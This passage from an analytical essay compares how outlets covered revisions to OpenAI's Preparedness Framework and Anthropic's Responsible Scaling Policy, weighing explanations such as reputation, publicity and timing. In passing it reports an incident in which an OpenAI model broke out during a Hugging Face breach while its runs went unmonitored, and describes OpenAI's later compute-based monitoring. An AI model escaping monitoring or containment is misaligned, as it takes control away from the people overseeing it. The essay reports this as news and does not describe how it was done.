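At least five established outlets covered it, and at least three covered the April 2025 revision. Both figures are loose minimums from searches that weren't designed to count stories, so they can't fairly be compared with the 12 or more outlets that covered v3.0 of the RSP.

Most headlines described OpenAI as getting stricter, such as *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* in the trade magazine Infosecurity (Maundrill, 2026). SecurityWeek concentrated on the pauses and the new security measures. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) went further than OpenAI's post, saying that the company admitted its rulebook was outdated and was "rewriting the whole thing".

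The word "rewriting" may have come from a briefing that OpenAI gave reporters that day. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) used it too. Its only quotation, about the urgency of the work, came from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) was more critical. It highlighted Pachocki's admission that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that broke out, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI was less blunt in its post, saying that its monitoring hadn't covered every run in which models used tools.

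Axios and Constantin wrote that most of the framework dated from 2023. They were partly right about the Critical threshold for hacking, half of which OpenAI had kept word for word. But OpenAI had replaced the grading system, the release rule and much of the list of dangers in April 2025. Reporters had made the same mistake about v3.0 of the RSP.

Constantin also described the monitoring as taking up a fifth of the machine, but OpenAI's 20% is a share of the computing used by the monitored models, which is less than OpenAI's total computing.

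The Financial Times reported around the same time that OpenAI had split up the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this, saying the company hadn't disbanded the team and that the leaders for each danger reported to its head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The Next Web replied that this was the arrangement it had described.

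Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar criticised OpenAI as well as Anthropic that summer. On September 2, Casar cited OpenAI's paused run as an example for Anthropic to follow, but OpenAI had already restarted it.

### Why did the reactions differ?

Five explanations seem plausible, and each has at least one case against it:

| Explanation | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|
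| Anthropic's reputation for safety protected it | Friendly coverage of v2.0, hostile quotes about OpenAI in April 2025 | Blunt headlines about v3.0, mostly uncritical coverage of OpenAI in August 2026 |
| Anthropic attracted more attention | v3.0 | v2.2 and the amendments after v3.0, which established outlets seem to have ignored |
| Anthropic's promise was plainer | v3.0 | v2.1, which dropped an equally plain promise that went unreported for 52 days |
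| The company offered the story itself | v3.0, OpenAI in August 2026 | OpenAI's change to fine-tuning, which Adler found unaided |
| The timing was newsworthy | v3.0 and the Pentagon dispute, OpenAI in August 2026 and the Hugging Face break-in | v2.2, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4 |

The clauses about rivals offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because both companies adopted one. Anthropic did so six months earlier and with fewer conditions, and the press hardly noticed. OpenAI's clause drew accusations of a race to the bottom within a day. The difference may reflect where the clauses appeared rather than a double standard in Anthropic's favour. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), devoted a paragraph to its clause, while Anthropic had put its own in a footnote, so a reporter who read only the announcements would have found OpenAI's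 clause and missed Anthropic's.

The choice of sources also suggests that reporters treated the two companies differently. Goldman and Kahn quoted or paraphrased eight people from outside OpenAI in one story, while the seven reports on v3.0 together quoted or paraphrased one outside expert on the policy. Reporters may have trusted Anthropic's account more, but it is just as possible that they were hurrying to match TIME's exclusive. Axios quoted no outsiders about OpenAI in August 2026 either.

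A reputation for caution can also hurt a company. Futurism's complaint that v3.0 contradicted Anthropic's reason for existing would make less sense about a company that had never set itself apart on safety. Anthropic's reputation may therefore have hurt it when it dropped its best-known promise, though it may have helped when the company changed a footnote.

TIME noted that no rival had made so overt a pledge to pause, but the difference seems to lie more in publicity than in wording. OpenAI's instruction to "halt further development" is about as plain as anything in the RSP, though it appears in a table that few people outside the field will have read.

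Of the five explanations, the company's effort to publicize its revision fits the cases best. Coverage was widest when Anthropic gave TIME an interview, fairly wide when OpenAI briefed reporters, and thin or absent when Anthropic only updated a web page. Companies' announcements also influenced what reporters wrote. OpenAI disclosed in its April 2025 announcement that it was dropping persuasion, and that became the headline. Anthropic's web summary similarly shaped CNBC's story on v2.1.

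Even this explanation has a weakness, because companies put more effort into announcing bigger changes. The decision to drop the pause would probably have become news without TIME, but it would have come out later and through a critic.

The effect of timing is harder to separate from other factors. OpenAI was already under suspicion in April 2025, since The Decoder mentioned reports that it had cut its safety reviews short, and Goldman and Kahn noted that it had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. This may have led reporters to examine the new framework more closely. It may also be why Adler read it so carefully, although a former OpenAI safety researcher would know which promises to look for anyway.

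These cases can't establish any of the explanations. They involve two companies and fewer than ten revisions, several explanations apply to the same event, and the searches for coverage of Anthropic were more thorough than those for OpenAI. No OpenAI revision so far has removed a promise to stop, as v3.0 did. OpenAI's next framework may provide a better test. If OpenAI drops the instruction to halt development and says so only in a changelog, how quickly anyone reports it will show how much Anthropic's interview with TIME mattered.
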